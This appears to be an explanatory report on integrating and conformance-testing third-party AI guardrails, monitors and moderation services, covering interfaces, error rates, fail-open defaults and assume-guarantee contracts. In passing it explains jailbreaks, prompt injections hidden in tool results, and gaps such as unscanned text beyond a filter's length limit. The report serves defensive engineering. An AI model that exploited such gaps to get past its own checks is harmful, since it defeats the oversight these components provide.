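# Interface Contracts and Conformance Testing for Third-Party AI Safety Components

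## Safety components bought from third parties

A safety component is a filter, guardrail or monitor that checks an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions. It is separate from the main model, which is the AI model that does the user's task. Companies that build AI products often buy or download safety components instead of making their own. The maker of a component is its supplier, and the company that builds it into a product is the integrator. The main model may come from another company, so an integrator can be responsible for a product when it made neither the model nor the safety components.

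Other industries write a specification for each part they buy and test every supplier's version against it. How well this practice carries over to AI depends on what the safety components do, where they sit in a product and how much an integrator can learn about them.

### One request, from input to log

Suppose a shop runs a support agent whose main model can write replies and call tools (functions in the shop's other software). A customer asks the agent to cancel an order.

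An input check reads the message first, looking for requests that the shop does not want to serve and for attacks, such as jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model drop its rules) and prompt injections (instructions meant to override the developer's). AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes this step in Amazon's hosted service, which checks the message against every configured policy in parallel. If any policy triggers, the customer gets a preset refusal and the service discards the main model's work.

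If the message passes, the main model proposes a tool call, in this case a cancellation with an order number. A tool-call check examines the proposal before the shop's software carries it out. For actions with side effects, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends pausing the run. The software records the pending call instead of executing it, and the run resumes where it stopped after a person or a policy approves or rejects the call. The tool's output also needs a check, because an attacker can plant instructions in an order note or a web page that the agent will read. *MAS-Guard* (2026) presents a research system for guarding agents that has separate checks for injections typed by users and injections hidden in tool results.

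The output check examines each reply before the customer sees it. Amazon's service either replaces a reply that fails with the preset message or masks the sensitive parts, and it passes other replies through unchanged. This check catches cases that no input check could, since a harmless-looking request sometimes produces a harmful answer, as Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* points out. It also adds delay. A product may have to hold text back until the result arrives, and OpenAI's moderation service returns scores for a streamed reply only once the whole reply is complete.

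The last component is the log. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a service that applies rules to tool calls, records every decision so that security staff can audit it.

Few products need every one of these checks, and a check may not run everywhere. In OpenAI's agent software, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that writes the final answer. If the shop's agent hands the cancellation to a second agent, which consults a third, neither kind of guardrail runs in the middle of the chain. Tool guardrails run only on the tools the developer attaches them to. OpenAI's moderation service checks the arguments of a tool call and the tool's output, but not tool names or descriptions. A very accurate component can therefore protect a product badly because of where the integrator put it.

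### Kinds of component and their suppliers

A guardrail model is a trained classifier that reads content and returns a verdict such as safe or unsafe, often with the category of harm. Several companies publish guardrail models as open weights, which anyone can download and run. Those in current use include Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, Google's ShieldGemma, IBM's Granite Guardian and Nvidia's Nemotron safety models. Many guardrail models have a fixed taxonomy, or list of harm categories, learned in training. Others apply rules that the integrator supplies at the moment of use. The two models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) label content under the integrator's policy, and the model in Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) answers a yes-or-no question that the integrator writes. Mistral's reason is that the same text can be fine in a tool for security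 researchers and harmful on a mental-health platform.

Hosted moderation services do the same job over a network connection, with the model running on the supplier's machines. OpenAI offers one for free and advises developers to treat its scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block. Amazon charges for its service, which customers can call without using any of the main models that Amazon hosts. AI firewalls sit in the network path in front of an application. Cloudflare sells one, and Fastly (2026) announced another on September 21. On November 20, 2026, Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails* listed 17 products from suppliers including Akamai and F5. Five of the products were open source or had an open-source edition.

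A rule-based filter applies conditions that a person has written, such as a list of banned words, a text pattern or a permission. The rules in AWS's AgentCore can allow or forbid a tool call based on who is asking, the tool and the parameters, and can require approval before a transfer. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit allows, denies or holds each tool call for approval, and leaves checks on the model's text to other products. A rule-based filter is much easier to test than a classifier because it always gives the same verdict on the same call in the same circumstances, but it covers only the cases its writer foresaw.

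Classifiers have a different weakness. *AgentTrust* (2026), a paper that proposes a rival checker for agents' tool use, argues that Llama Guard's verdict on a command that erases an entire disk will depend on the surrounding text, when what matters is that nobody can undo the action. The paper promotes its own system, but the point holds for any model trained to judge the content of conversations.

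A monitor watches what an agent does. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes a separate AI model that reads transcripts of finished actions and flags suspicious ones for human reviewers, who decide what to do. Other monitors intervene before an action happens. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* presents a commercial monitor for coding agents with three stages. Fixed rules approve or deny 55% of actions outright in the company's own traffic. A cheap language model screens the rest and passes about 6% of all actions to a stronger model, which makes the final decision.

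A single product can combine different kinds of component. Apollo Research's Watcher Live contains a rule-based filter and two models from other companies, by default one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Suppliers of safety components are often integrators themselves.

### Counting the errors

A component that sorts content into safe and unsafe can go wrong in two ways, and all the usual measures come from four counts. Here is an invented test with 1,000 requests:

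| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe requests | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of unsafe requests that the component blocks, 90 out of 100, or 90%. The miss rate is the remainder, 10%. Specificity is the share of safe requests that it lets through, 855 out of 900, or 95%, and the false alarm rate is the other 5%. Precision starts from the blocked requests and asks how many of them deserved it: 90 out of 135, or about 67%. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

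F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In the example it comes to about 0.77.

F1 is popular because it penalizes both a component that blocks everything and one that blocks nothing, but it also depends on the share of unsafe requests in the test set. If the same component, with the same miss rate and false alarm rate, receives 10,000 requests of which 100 are unsafe, it still blocks 90 of the unsafe ones but now also blocks 495 safe ones. Precision falls to about 15% and F1 to 0.26. That share varies about as widely in real test sets. Of the three that Artificial Analysis used, ToxicChat is roughly 7% toxic, while 200 of the 450 prompts in XSTest are unsafe. A requirement stated in terms of F1 would therefore also have to specify that share. Miss rate and false alarm rate don't depend on it, though they still depend on how hard the test items are.

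Test results for a component that returns a score, as many do, depend on the threshold at which the integrator chooses to block. Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection* describes a firewall that scores each prompt from 1 to 99, with low numbers for likely attacks. Blocking only scores under 20 will stop few legitimate prompts but miss subtler attacks, while raising the threshold to 50 will catch more attacks but block more legitimate prompts. Each threshold has its own miss rate and false alarm rate, together called the operating point, and a test result applies to the operating point the tester used.

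A supplier's own figures depend on how it tested its product. Apollo Research reports that Watcher Live catches 92.9% of high-severity failures and blocks no benign tool calls. The company tested it on 1,965 tool calls that it had graded for severity from 1 to 10, counting 8 to 10 as high-severity and 1 to 3 as benign. Calls graded 4 to 7, presumably the hardest for a monitor, count towards neither figure. The company also chose its models and thresholds to do well on its own evaluations. These choices don't make the figures wrong, but a 93% catch rate from another supplier, measured on a different test set, could mean something quite different.

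### What an integrator can see

An integrator that doubts such figures can run its own test. This usually has to be a black-box test, in which the tester sends in inputs and compares the outputs with the right answers, without seeing inside the component. There is little alternative with a hosted service, since the supplier keeps the weights and training data. Open weights let the integrator keep a copy that nobody else will alter. But the integrator cannot learn which prompts the model will miss by reading several billion numbers, so the practical method is still to test it.

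Hosted components can also change after testing. AWS periodically and automatically updates the models under its guardrails, and recommends that customers keep testing. OpenAI plans to upgrade its moderation model continuously and warns that policies that rely on its scores may need recalibration. Neither company's guide mentions advance notice. OpenAI's *Moderations*, the technical reference for the service, offers a partial remedy by listing a model name dated September 26, 2024, beside the name that always points to the latest version. The performance figures in OpenAI's information sheet for developers date from that day and cover no later datasets or models. An integrator that picks "latest" may therefore be using a different model from the one the published figures describe.

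### Conformance tests and benchmarks

Artificial Analysis benchmarked guardrail models by giving each one the same 7,232 prompts and ranking them by average F1. The firm describes the analysis as independent, though it worked in partnership with Nvidia, which had several models in the ranking. Such a ranking helps a buyer choose between products, but it doesn't show whether the top one is good enough or whether the fifth would have been good enough too.

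The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run and advised on conformance tests for decades. NIST's *Overview of Conformance Testing* (1999) defines them as tests of whether a product meets the requirements of a standard or specification. It states that conformity assessment, the wider activity, does not judge whether one product is better than another. Under this definition, if nobody has specified the requirements, "there can be no conformance testing".

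Requirements can specify how a product must perform without describing its inside. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, illustrate this with a water pipe. A design standard prescribes copper of a given gauge, while a performance standard gives the pressure that the pipe must withstand and a method for testing it, and leaves the material to the manufacturer. Carnahan and Phelps prefer performance standards where possible because they leave room for innovation. An integrator who cannot look inside a guardrail could also check it only against a performance standard. But a standard gives assurance only about what it covers. In their other example, a standard for the safety of a coffee pot's cord gives no assurance about the heating element. Similarly, a test that covers only typed prompts would give no assurance about the actions of an agent that can cancel orders.

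*Conformance Testing*, a fuller NIST account by Gray, Goldfine and colleagues, describes a test suite as a collection of legal and illegal inputs with their expected results. An error proves that the product does not conform, but a product can pass every test and still not conform. Confidence in a pass grows with the number and variety of inputs, though trying them all is rarely possible. NIST calculates that a page with thirteen fields and three possible entries in each has 1,594,323 combinations. A guardrail has to accept free text, which allows far more.

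For a full programme of conformity assessment, NIST lists five usual requirements:

- a standard or specification;
- a test method standard or conformance clause, which defines what counts as conforming;
- a test suite or test tools, the most expensive part to develop;
- procedures detailed enough that a repeat of the test gives the same result;
- a qualified body to do the testing.

Gray and colleagues add that somebody must issue certificates and settle disputes. They also see a case for certificates that expire, because the technology, the test suite or the specification will probably change, and expiry forces a new test. A hosted guardrail may change well before its certificate expires.

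Some of this already exists for AI safety components, at least in rough form. Public sets of labelled prompts resemble a test suite, and some firms are willing to run them. Agreed requirements are harder to find. Artificial Analysis writes that guardrail models have no common standard for evaluation. When Microsoft introduced an open specification for enforcing policies on agents, it complained that there was "no single contract" for evaluating and enforcing them. A contract is, roughly, a statement of what a component assumes and what it guarantees in return. Which of NIST's five requirements can the makers and buyers of AI safety components already meet, and which would they still have to create?

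## What goes into a guardrail and what comes out

The first of NIST's five requirements is a specification. For a guardrail, a specification has to begin with the interface: what the integrator sends, what comes back, and what happens if nothing does. Guardrail models differ on all of these. When Artificial Analysis ran its test, it could not just send the same text to every model and compare the answers. It needed four kinds of set-up, and it published the prompts:

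| Set-up | What the tester added to each test item | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Native template | Nothing; the model's own template or service wraps the item | Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard 3 and 4, Nemotron 3 and 3.5 Content Safety, OpenAI's moderation service |
| Vendor prompt | Instructions that the supplier publishes | Two other Nemotron models from Nvidia, and WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI |
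| Tester's policy | A safety policy by Artificial Analysis | gpt-oss-safeguard, Granite Guardian, ShieldGemma |
| Classifier prompt | A short instruction to act as a safety filter | gpt-oss, a general-purpose model |

When a test uses a native template or a vendor prompt, the supplier has written everything except the test item. Artificial Analysis wrote part of what it was testing in the cases where it supplied a policy or a classifier prompt.

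### The text a guardrail judges

The simplest input is a single message. A guardrail that judges a reply often gets the user's question too, since "mix equal parts and wait an hour" could belong to a recipe or to instructions for a bomb. The prompt then has to specify which part of the text to judge. Nvidia's Llama 3.1 Nemotron Safety Guard 8B rates the user's message and the reply separately in one call. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), which studies guardrails that receive retrieved documents along with the conversation, uses prompts that limit the verdict to the last message. If a user spreads a harmful request over five messages, a guardrail that rates the whole conversation may catch it while one that rates only the last message misses it, even if the two score the same on single prompts.

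An interface can also accept material that the component never checks. Fiddler's *LiteLLM Guardrails* documents a hosted filter for personal data and secrets such as passwords. The filter accepts images and tool definitions but scans neither. By default it reads up to 50,000 characters of a request's messages and lets the rest through unscanned. An attacker could exceed that limit by pasting in a long document first, and a test suite of short prompts would not catch this.

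Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, define a guardrail's interface by six properties:

- what the guardrail judges, such as a request, a reply or an agent's behaviour;
- the structure of the interaction, from a single turn to a long series of tool calls;
- who is acting, for example one agent or several;
- how much of the context the guardrail sees;
- the policy it applies, if the integrator supplies one;
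- the format of the text, such as a chat transcript or a tool log.

A change in any of these gives the guardrail a kind of input that its supplier may never have tested.

### Prompts and taxonomies

Most current guardrail models are language models, so they read the content they check inside a longer prompt. An integrator that changes the prompt's wording is running a different classifier from the one the supplier measured. Some changes are easy to overlook, such as switching the marker at the end of Nvidia's prompt for Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B, which turns reasoning on or off. Artificial Analysis ranked the two modes as separate entries.

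Many prompts also contain the taxonomy, with a code for each category. The codes look standard, but their meaning depends on the list. The two Nvidia prompts in the test have 23 and 22 categories. They agree up to S13, and from there every code is off by one, because only the longer list has an "Other". Llama Guard 3 uses the list in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, which has 14 categories in a different order:

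| Code | Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Nemotron Reasoning 4B | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S6 | Suicide and Self Harm | Suicide and Self Harm | Specialized Advice |
| S11 | Threat | Threat | Self-Harm |
| S14 | Other | Manipulation | Code Interpreter Abuse |
| S16 | Fraud/Deception | Malware | (none) |

Suppose the shop with the support agent shows a helpline number whenever its Nvidia guardrail reports S6. If the shop switches to Llama Guard and keeps this rule, customers who ask for specialised advice will get the helpline, and customers who write about self-harm will not.

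Matching categories by name solves the numbering problem, but the lists also cover different things. Both Nvidia lists include profanity but not defamation, while Meta's includes defamation but not profanity. Two guardrails can therefore classify a message full of swear words differently and each be right by its own list, but a shared test suite can have only one right answer. In an extreme case, *Poly-Guard* (2025) reports average F1 scores of 0.002 for Microsoft's Azure Content Safety and 0.283 for Amazon's Bedrock guardrail on test items based on the EU's AI Act. These scores show that the products are poor filters for those rules, but they show very little about how well the products detect the harms they were built for.

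### Policies that the integrator writes

A guardrail that takes its policy at runtime avoids this mismatch, at least in principle, because the integrator can describe exactly what to block. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes the policy as its system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a model's input). IBM's Granite Guardian takes a criterion and outputs yes or no, and Google's ShieldGemma takes a guideline.

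The policy text then becomes part of the product under test. Artificial Analysis wrote one policy each for gpt-oss-safeguard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma and used it unchanged on all its datasets, but the three policies differ. The gpt-oss-safeguard policy has definitions, nine criteria and six worked examples, while the other two are a paragraph each. Granite Guardian's is the only one that mentions jailbreak attempts. ShieldGemma's leaves out sexual exploitation, which the other two include, and covers more than the four kinds of harm that Google advertises for the model. Some of the difference between these models' scores may come from the policies.

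The same policy can reach a guardrail in different prompts. Artificial Analysis asked gpt-oss-safeguard to answer in JSON, a structured text format, while the wrapper Mozilla.ai describes in *gpt-oss-safeguard* adds its own instruction to end the answer with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE".

A certificate for a model of this type would have to name the policy the laboratory used, and it would give little evidence of how the model performs for a business that writes its own. A laboratory could instead test whether the model follows a range of policies, including ones that contradict each other. Artificial Analysis wants future benchmarks to include such a test. The test may be useful for fixed-taxonomy models too, since the two types overlap. Meta lets users rewrite Llama Guard's category descriptions in the prompt, and Nvidia's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview* advertises custom policies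 as that model's main advantage.

### An adapter for two verdicts

Output formats vary as much as prompts. In Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding checks to AI products, the default parser looks for keywords and treats "yes" as unsafe. *nemoguardrails.llm.output_parsers* warns that "yes" means safe in the toolkit's fact-checking step, so the software must reverse the result. An integrator that missed this would block answers that passed the fact check and allow those that failed.

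The usual remedy is an adapter, a small program that translates each model's output into a common form. For the two Nvidia models it could work like this:

| | Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Nemotron Reasoning 4B | After the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | "User Safety": safe or unsafe | "Prompt harm": unharmful or harmful | Safe or unsafe |
| Reply | "Response Safety", omitted if there is no reply | "Response harm", "None" if there is no reply | Safe, unsafe or absent |
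| Harm category | List of categories | No field | Lost |
| Reasoning | None | Optional | Lost |
| Final verdict | | | Block if either part is unsafe |

The adapter lets the shop's software use either model interchangeably, but the shop loses the harm category, which the helpline rule depends on. The shop could keep the category as an optional field, but the rule would stop working whenever the shop used the 4B model. The adapter also hides the difference between the models' lists of categories. The 8B model can call a message unsafe because it belongs under "Other", a category the 4B model doesn't have.

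Mozilla.ai maintains an adapter for the 4B model in any-guardrail, an open-source library that gives many guardrails one interface. According to its documentation page, *Nemotron Content Safety*, the adapter keeps the verdicts on the prompt and the reply as two separate signals and stores the model's raw text. The raw text preserves the model's reasoning for people to read, but software can't easily act on that reasoning.

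Some models can return a third verdict, and the adapter's choice to treat it as safe or unsafe is a safety decision. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, for example, can label content "controversial". *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) counted that label as unsafe, and the model caught 84.0% of unsafe items, the highest recall of 14 models. Counting the label as safe would have reduced recall to 46.8% and put the model tenth. It would also have reduced the false alarm rate from about 46% to about 7%, as calculated from the paper's figures. Harsh and colleagues argue that a production system must either block or allow content, so a third verdict gives it no guidance. A company with human reviewers might disagree, because it could send them the controversial items.

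### Scores, thresholds and unfamiliar inputs

Neither Nvidia model's output format includes a score. Integrators can sometimes derive one. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* explains that the probability the model gives to the first token of its answer can serve as the probability of "unsafe", to which the integrator then applies a threshold. Other products return a severity from 0 to 7 or, like Cloudflare's firewall, a score where low means dangerous. Even if integrators rescaled all these scores to run from 0 to 1, a threshold of 0.8 could still produce very different miss rates in two products.

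A threshold set for one kind of input may not work for another, even with the same model. Pham and colleagues studied this and, more broadly, whether a guardrail trained on one interface works on others. They had a language model rewrite 1,000 cases from public safety datasets as conversations, records of an agent's tool use and records of several agents working together. They then trained UniGuard, a modified version of the smallest Qwen3Guard, on these and the original prompts and replies, a total of 8,482 examples.

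The training had three objectives. The model had to label each example correctly. It had to give different versions of the same case similar internal representations. And its confidence had to match its reliability. For this last objective, let c be the model's confidence in its verdict on one version of a case, and r the average probability that it gives to the right label across the other versions in the batch. The penalty is

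0.2 × max(0, c − r − 0.05)² + 0.1 × max(0, r − c − 0.05)²

If c is 0.9 and r is 0.6, the guardrail is overconfident and the penalty is 0.0125. If the two values are swapped, the guardrail is underconfident and the penalty is half as large, because underconfidence only sends more work to the reviewers, while overconfidence lets harm through without review.

The researchers then tested UniGuard on three benchmarks with interfaces that were new to it. ATBench has long records of agents' tool use in an unfamiliar format. PolicyGuardBench pairs agents' actions with a policy, and DynaBench pairs conversations with one. These are the F1 scores, out of 100:

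| Model | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, the starting point | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| UniGuard 0.6B | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |
| AgentDoG 4B, built for agent records | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| PolicyGuard 4B, built for policies | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |

The starting model scores 85.2 on prompts from the WildGuard test set but only 9.8 on agent records, a weakness that a buyer who saw only the first score would miss. UniGuard gained 45 points on average across the new interfaces and stayed within about a point of the starting model on ordinary prompts and replies. Without the objective that aligns different versions of a case, UniGuard's average fell by 20.5 points.

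For the threshold experiment, the researchers used held-out cases from their own dataset to choose a confidence level at which the model would decide at least 80% of cases itself and send the rest to a reviewer. On the three new benchmarks, UniGuard decided 73%, 78% and 76% of cases, much closer to the 80% target than a version trained without the confidence penalty, which decided 34%, 42% and 41%.

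These results are good evidence that interfaces matter, but weaker evidence that UniGuard has solved the problem. A component that flagged every item in a test set that was half unsafe would have an F1 of 66.7, so a score in the mid-sixties may not mean much without the false positive and false negative rates. PolicyGuard still scores almost 23 points higher on the task it was built for. The training data are also synthetic, and Pham and colleagues don't claim that the model works with new tools or new kinds of harm.

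### Streaming and delay

Many products stream replies, showing the text while the main model is still writing. A guardrail for such a product can judge unfinished text or wait for the end. *SentGuard* (2026) presents a research model that judges unfinished replies. The model gives its verdict (safe, uncertain or unsafe) before its evidence, so the product can stop the reply without waiting for an explanation. A guardrail that waits for the end has more text to judge, but unless the product holds the text back, the customer may already have read it when the verdict arrives.

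Two products may therefore need different streaming arrangements even if their verdicts on finished text agree. The settings can also differ between requests. LiteLLM is a gateway that passes requests from applications to many companies' models and can call guardrails on the way. It lets an integrator apply a guardrail only to streamed requests or only to unstreamed ones, with separate choices for input and output. Artificial Analysis ran its test without streaming, so its results don't cover unfinished text.

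Delay limits which guardrails a product can use. Fiddler's filter can run in parallel with the main model to save time, but then it can only accept or reject the request, because the main model has already received the text that the filter would have redacted. Retries add to the worst-case delay. In LiteLLM's gateway, a check with a five-second time limit and one retry can take ten seconds.

### When no verdict arrives

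If a guardrail crashes, times out or returns nonsense, the product can either block the request (fail closed) or let it through (fail open). Failing closed is safer, but an outage at the guardrail's supplier will then take the whole product down.

Suppliers have chosen different defaults for errors and timeouts. LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* describes a guardrail that by default fails open after an error and waits up to 30 seconds. LiteLLM's *PANW Prisma AIRS* describes a Palo Alto Networks guardrail that fails closed and waits up to 10 seconds. An integrator that replaced one with the other and kept the defaults would change how its product behaves in an outage, even if both guardrails catch the same attacks.

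The definition of a failure varies too. NeuralTrust has an optional fail-open setting that applies to every unsuccessful response from its service, including those caused by refused credentials or too many requests. With that setting on, an expired password would silently switch off the check, and a burst of traffic could do the same.

Two products can follow the same published interface and still let an unscanned request through. LiteLLM's gateway fails closed by default, meaning it blocks the request if the guardrail returns an error or doesn't respond. Fiddler's filter follows LiteLLM's interface, but if one of its own detectors times out, by default it returns a normal success message with the answer "NONE", which means it found nothing wrong. The gateway can't recognise this as a failure, so it lets the unscanned request through. Fiddler documents the problem and tells customers with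 sensitive applications to set both products to fail closed.

Unreadable output causes a similar problem. Mozilla.ai's adapter for the Nemotron 4B model blocks the request if it can't find a verdict on the prompt. Its adapter for the model described in *Llama Guard* passes anything that doesn't contain the word "unsafe". If both models returned an empty answer, the library would block one request and pass the other. Empty answers do occur. Nvidia's *Content Safety* explains that a reasoning model can use up its allowance of tokens (pieces of words) before it reaches a verdict, and that the parser typically treats the result as unsafe. One of Nvidia's sample configurations for a reasoning guardrail allows 2,048 tokens and another allows 400, so the choice of sample could affect how many safe requests a product blocks.

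Benchmarks can miss these failures. Harsh and colleagues excluded error outputs from their scores, which is reasonable for comparing classifiers, but a product still has to handle the requests that produced those errors. A conformance test could deliberately cut the connection, delay the answer and send malformed output, and check each time whether the product blocked the request.

Logs need to distinguish content that a guardrail checked and found safe from content that it never checked. LiteLLM logs every request that it lets through after an error, with an identifier for the call. Each response from AWS's *ApplyGuardrail* includes the number of characters the guardrail checked and the total, which would expose a length limit like Fiddler's. To reconstruct a decision, an auditor would also need the model version, the policy text and the threshold. A product that doesn't log these can't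 be compared fairly with its replacement.

### Existing common interfaces

Several groups have tried to standardise parts of this. LiteLLM's *[BETA] Generic Guardrail API* is the closest to an open interface between suppliers and integrators, since any supplier can connect a guardrail by following the published format. The gateway sends the text, with optional images, tool calls and other details, and the guardrail returns one of three answers: block, proceed, or proceed with changes.

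ApplyGuardrail is the interface to Amazon's own guardrails. Amazon has since added InvokeGuardrailChecks, which only returns scores from 0 to 1 and leaves the decision to the customer, according to the developer blog Classmethod. Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail standardises the output. According to its *Types* reference, every guardrail returns a yes-or-no verdict, but fields such as the score may be empty. The closest thing to a shared list of harm categories comes from the industry consortium MLCommons. Llama Guard 3 uses the 13 hazards on that list and adds one of its own.

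| Interface | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM's guardrail API | Request format and three possible answers | Harm categories, thresholds, failures inside the supplier's service |
| AWS's ApplyGuardrail | Input or output, guardrail version, action taken, amount of text checked | Other suppliers' products, changes to the underlying models |
| any-guardrail | One output format with a yes-or-no verdict | Scores, which may be missing, and the handling of unreadable output |
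| MLCommons hazard list | Names of harm categories | Message format, and how severe content must be to count |

None of the four limits how many unsafe items a guardrail may miss or how many safe ones it may block. They also don't always use terms the same way. In LiteLLM's interface, "GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED" means the guardrail has changed the text and the request should proceed. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* shows that Amazon uses the same term for both masked and blocked text. An adapter that copied Amazon's answer straight into LiteLLM's format would make the gateway proceed with a request that Amazon's guardrail had blocked.

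## Stating a component's promise as a contract

An interface fixes the form of a guardrail's answers. A contract also specifies how good those answers must be and under what conditions. Software engineers have written such contracts for decades, using a method that Bertrand Meyer set out in 1992 and called design by contract. Each routine in a program has preconditions, which its caller must meet, and postconditions, which the routine must then satisfy. For example, the contract for a square-root routine can require a non-negative input and a result correct to six decimal places. If another part of the program passes it −4, the fault lies with that part, and the routine doesn't have to deliver any particular result.

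Whole components can have contracts too. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (Delahaye and Caillaud, 2008) describes why makers of cars and aircraft needed them. These companies used to design most of a vehicle in-house but later began buying entire subsystems from suppliers, so they found more design errors late, when they put the parts together. Assume-guarantee contracts are one response, and Albert Benveniste and colleagues published a general theory of them in 2018.

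### Assumptions, guarantees and refinement

A contract is a pair (A, G). The assumption A is the set of behaviours in which the component's surroundings act as they should. The guarantee G is the set of behaviours that the supplier promises whenever A holds. If M is the set of everything a component can do, the component satisfies the contract when

M ∩ A ⊆ G

In words, everything the component does in the right surroundings lies within the promise.

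Each behaviour of a phone charger is a pair of voltages, one coming in from the wall and one going out to the phone. The charger's contract assumes 220 to 240 volts from the wall and guarantees 4.8 to 5.2 volts to the phone. A charger that delivers 5.1 volts throughout that input range satisfies the contract. It still satisfies the contract if it melts at 400 volts, because the assumption didn't hold.

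Refinement is the relation that lets one contract stand in for another. A new contract (A₁, G₁) refines an old one (A₂, G₂) if it assumes no more and guarantees no less:

A₁ ⊇ A₂ and G₁ ⊆ G₂

The second condition can look backwards, but a smaller set of permitted behaviours is a stronger promise. Here are three possible replacements for the charger:

| Replacement | Assumes from the wall | Guarantees to the phone | Refines the old contract? |
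|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100–240 V | 4.9–5.1 V | Yes |
| Y | 230–240 V | 4.95–5.05 V | No, because the wall may supply 220 V |
| Z | 100–240 V | 4.7–5.1 V | No, because the phone may get 4.7 V |

Charger Y is the most precise of the three but still can't replace the old one. Delahaye and Caillaud's formal definition also limits the comparison of guarantees to cases where the old assumption holds. A charger whose output sagged to 4.7 volts on American current could therefore replace the old one in a European home, where the old promise applied.

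Refinement is the textbook condition for safe substitution. The new contract's assumption is no stronger than the old one's, so surroundings that met the old assumption also meet the new one, and the new supplier's promise applies. That promise is at least as strong as the old one, so every other part of the product that relied on the old promise can still rely on it. The integrator only has to compare the two contracts, not re-examine the whole product. Cimatti and Tonetta, who developed a formal framework for contracts, count the reuse of independently designed components among the main goals of the approach.

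The argument applies only to what the contract mentions. If the charger's contract leaves out the shape of the plug, charger X may not fit the socket. The shop in the earlier example showed customers a helpline whenever its guardrail reported category S6. A contract that covered only the miss rate would have allowed the shop to switch to Llama Guard, even though the switch broke this rule.

### Promises with a probability

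A learned filter always misses something, so a supplier that promised to catch every unsafe message would break the contract almost at once. Delahaye and Caillaud therefore add to the contract a probability distribution over some of the component's inputs. A component satisfies the contract at level β if, when those inputs follow the stated distribution, its behaviour stays within the guarantee with probability above β, whatever values the other inputs take. In their example, a manufacturer tells a supplier how the inputs will be distributed and asks for a part that works in 90% of runs. *Probabilistic Contracts* (Legay, Delahaye and Caillaud, 2011) develops the theory further, covers reliability and availability, and shows that known verification methods can check both satisfaction and refinement.

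The distribution belongs to the contract, not to the component, and for a filter this matters a great deal. Suppose a filter misses 2% of unsafe requests in plain wording and 40% of those that the user has disguised, for example as a line in a play. If one unsafe request in 20 is disguised, the miss rate is

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 40% = 3.9%

If half are disguised, the same filter has a miss rate of 21%. A supplier that promised at most 5% would keep the promise at one company and break it at another with the same filter. Refinement in Delahaye and Caillaud's theory therefore also requires both contracts to use the same distribution for the inputs they share. A contract that promises a miss rate of 4% on one company's traffic can't replace one that promises 5% on another's.

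Chance can also come from inside the component. *Probabilistic contracts for component-based design* presents a theory in which probabilities describe the component's own behaviour, such as its internal choices or its reliability. A guardrail built on a language model can be subject to both sources of chance, since users differ in what they send and the model may give different verdicts on the same message if it samples its answers.

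Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, adapted the idea to AI agents. A contract there has preconditions, invariants that must hold throughout a session, limits on the agent's actions, and recovery steps. Some constraints are hard, such as never revealing personal data, and one violation breaks the contract. Others are soft, such as keeping a professional tone, and the agent may violate them briefly if it recovers. An agent "(p, δ, k)-satisfies" the contract over a session of T steps if two things are true:

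- With probability at least p, the agent violates no hard constraint at any step.
- With probability at least p, whenever the share of soft constraints that hold falls below 1 − δ, it is back to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

With ten soft constraints and δ = 0.1, the agent may break one at any given time. If it breaks two, it has k steps to satisfy at least one of them again.

Others have read p, δ and k differently. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, describe a contract that holds with probability p, at confidence 1 − δ, over windows of k steps. *AgentAssay* (2026), which presents a method for testing agents, requires a success rate above p over k consecutive observations while a measure of drift stays below δ. Bhardwaj's definition contains no confidence level, because confidence enters only when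 someone estimates p from tests, which is a separate problem. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, restate the original definition and correct another misreading, in which soft compliance may never dip by more than δ, even for one step. A supplier and an integrator who both signed "(0.95, 0.05, 10)" could have agreed to different things, so a contract should state its conditions in full.

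The contract should also state the session length alongside the three parameters. If an agent complies at each step with probability 0.99, independently, it gets through 100 steps without a violation only 37% of the time. To reach p = 0.99 over those 100 steps, it could break a hard constraint only about once in 10,000 steps. Bhardwaj shows that recovery helps a lot with soft constraints. If the agent repairs 95% of its violations in time, the chance that it repairs every violation in the session is at least 95%. A filter can't benefit much from recovery, because a later step can't take back a harmful reply that a customer has already read.

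### A contract for an input filter

Here is how the shop might write a contract for the filter that reads its customers' messages. The figures are invented.

| | Subject | Term |
|---|---|---|
| **Assumes** | Input | One customer message in plain text |
| | Languages | English or Spanish |
| | Length | At most 8,000 characters |
| | Traffic | At most 50 messages a second, in the same mix as the shop's June sample |
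| | Policy | Version 2.1 of the shop's policy, inside the supplier's own prompt |
| | Use | The shop blocks every message for which it has no verdict |
| **Guarantees** | Verdict | "Allow" or "block", with the clause that a blocked message breaks |
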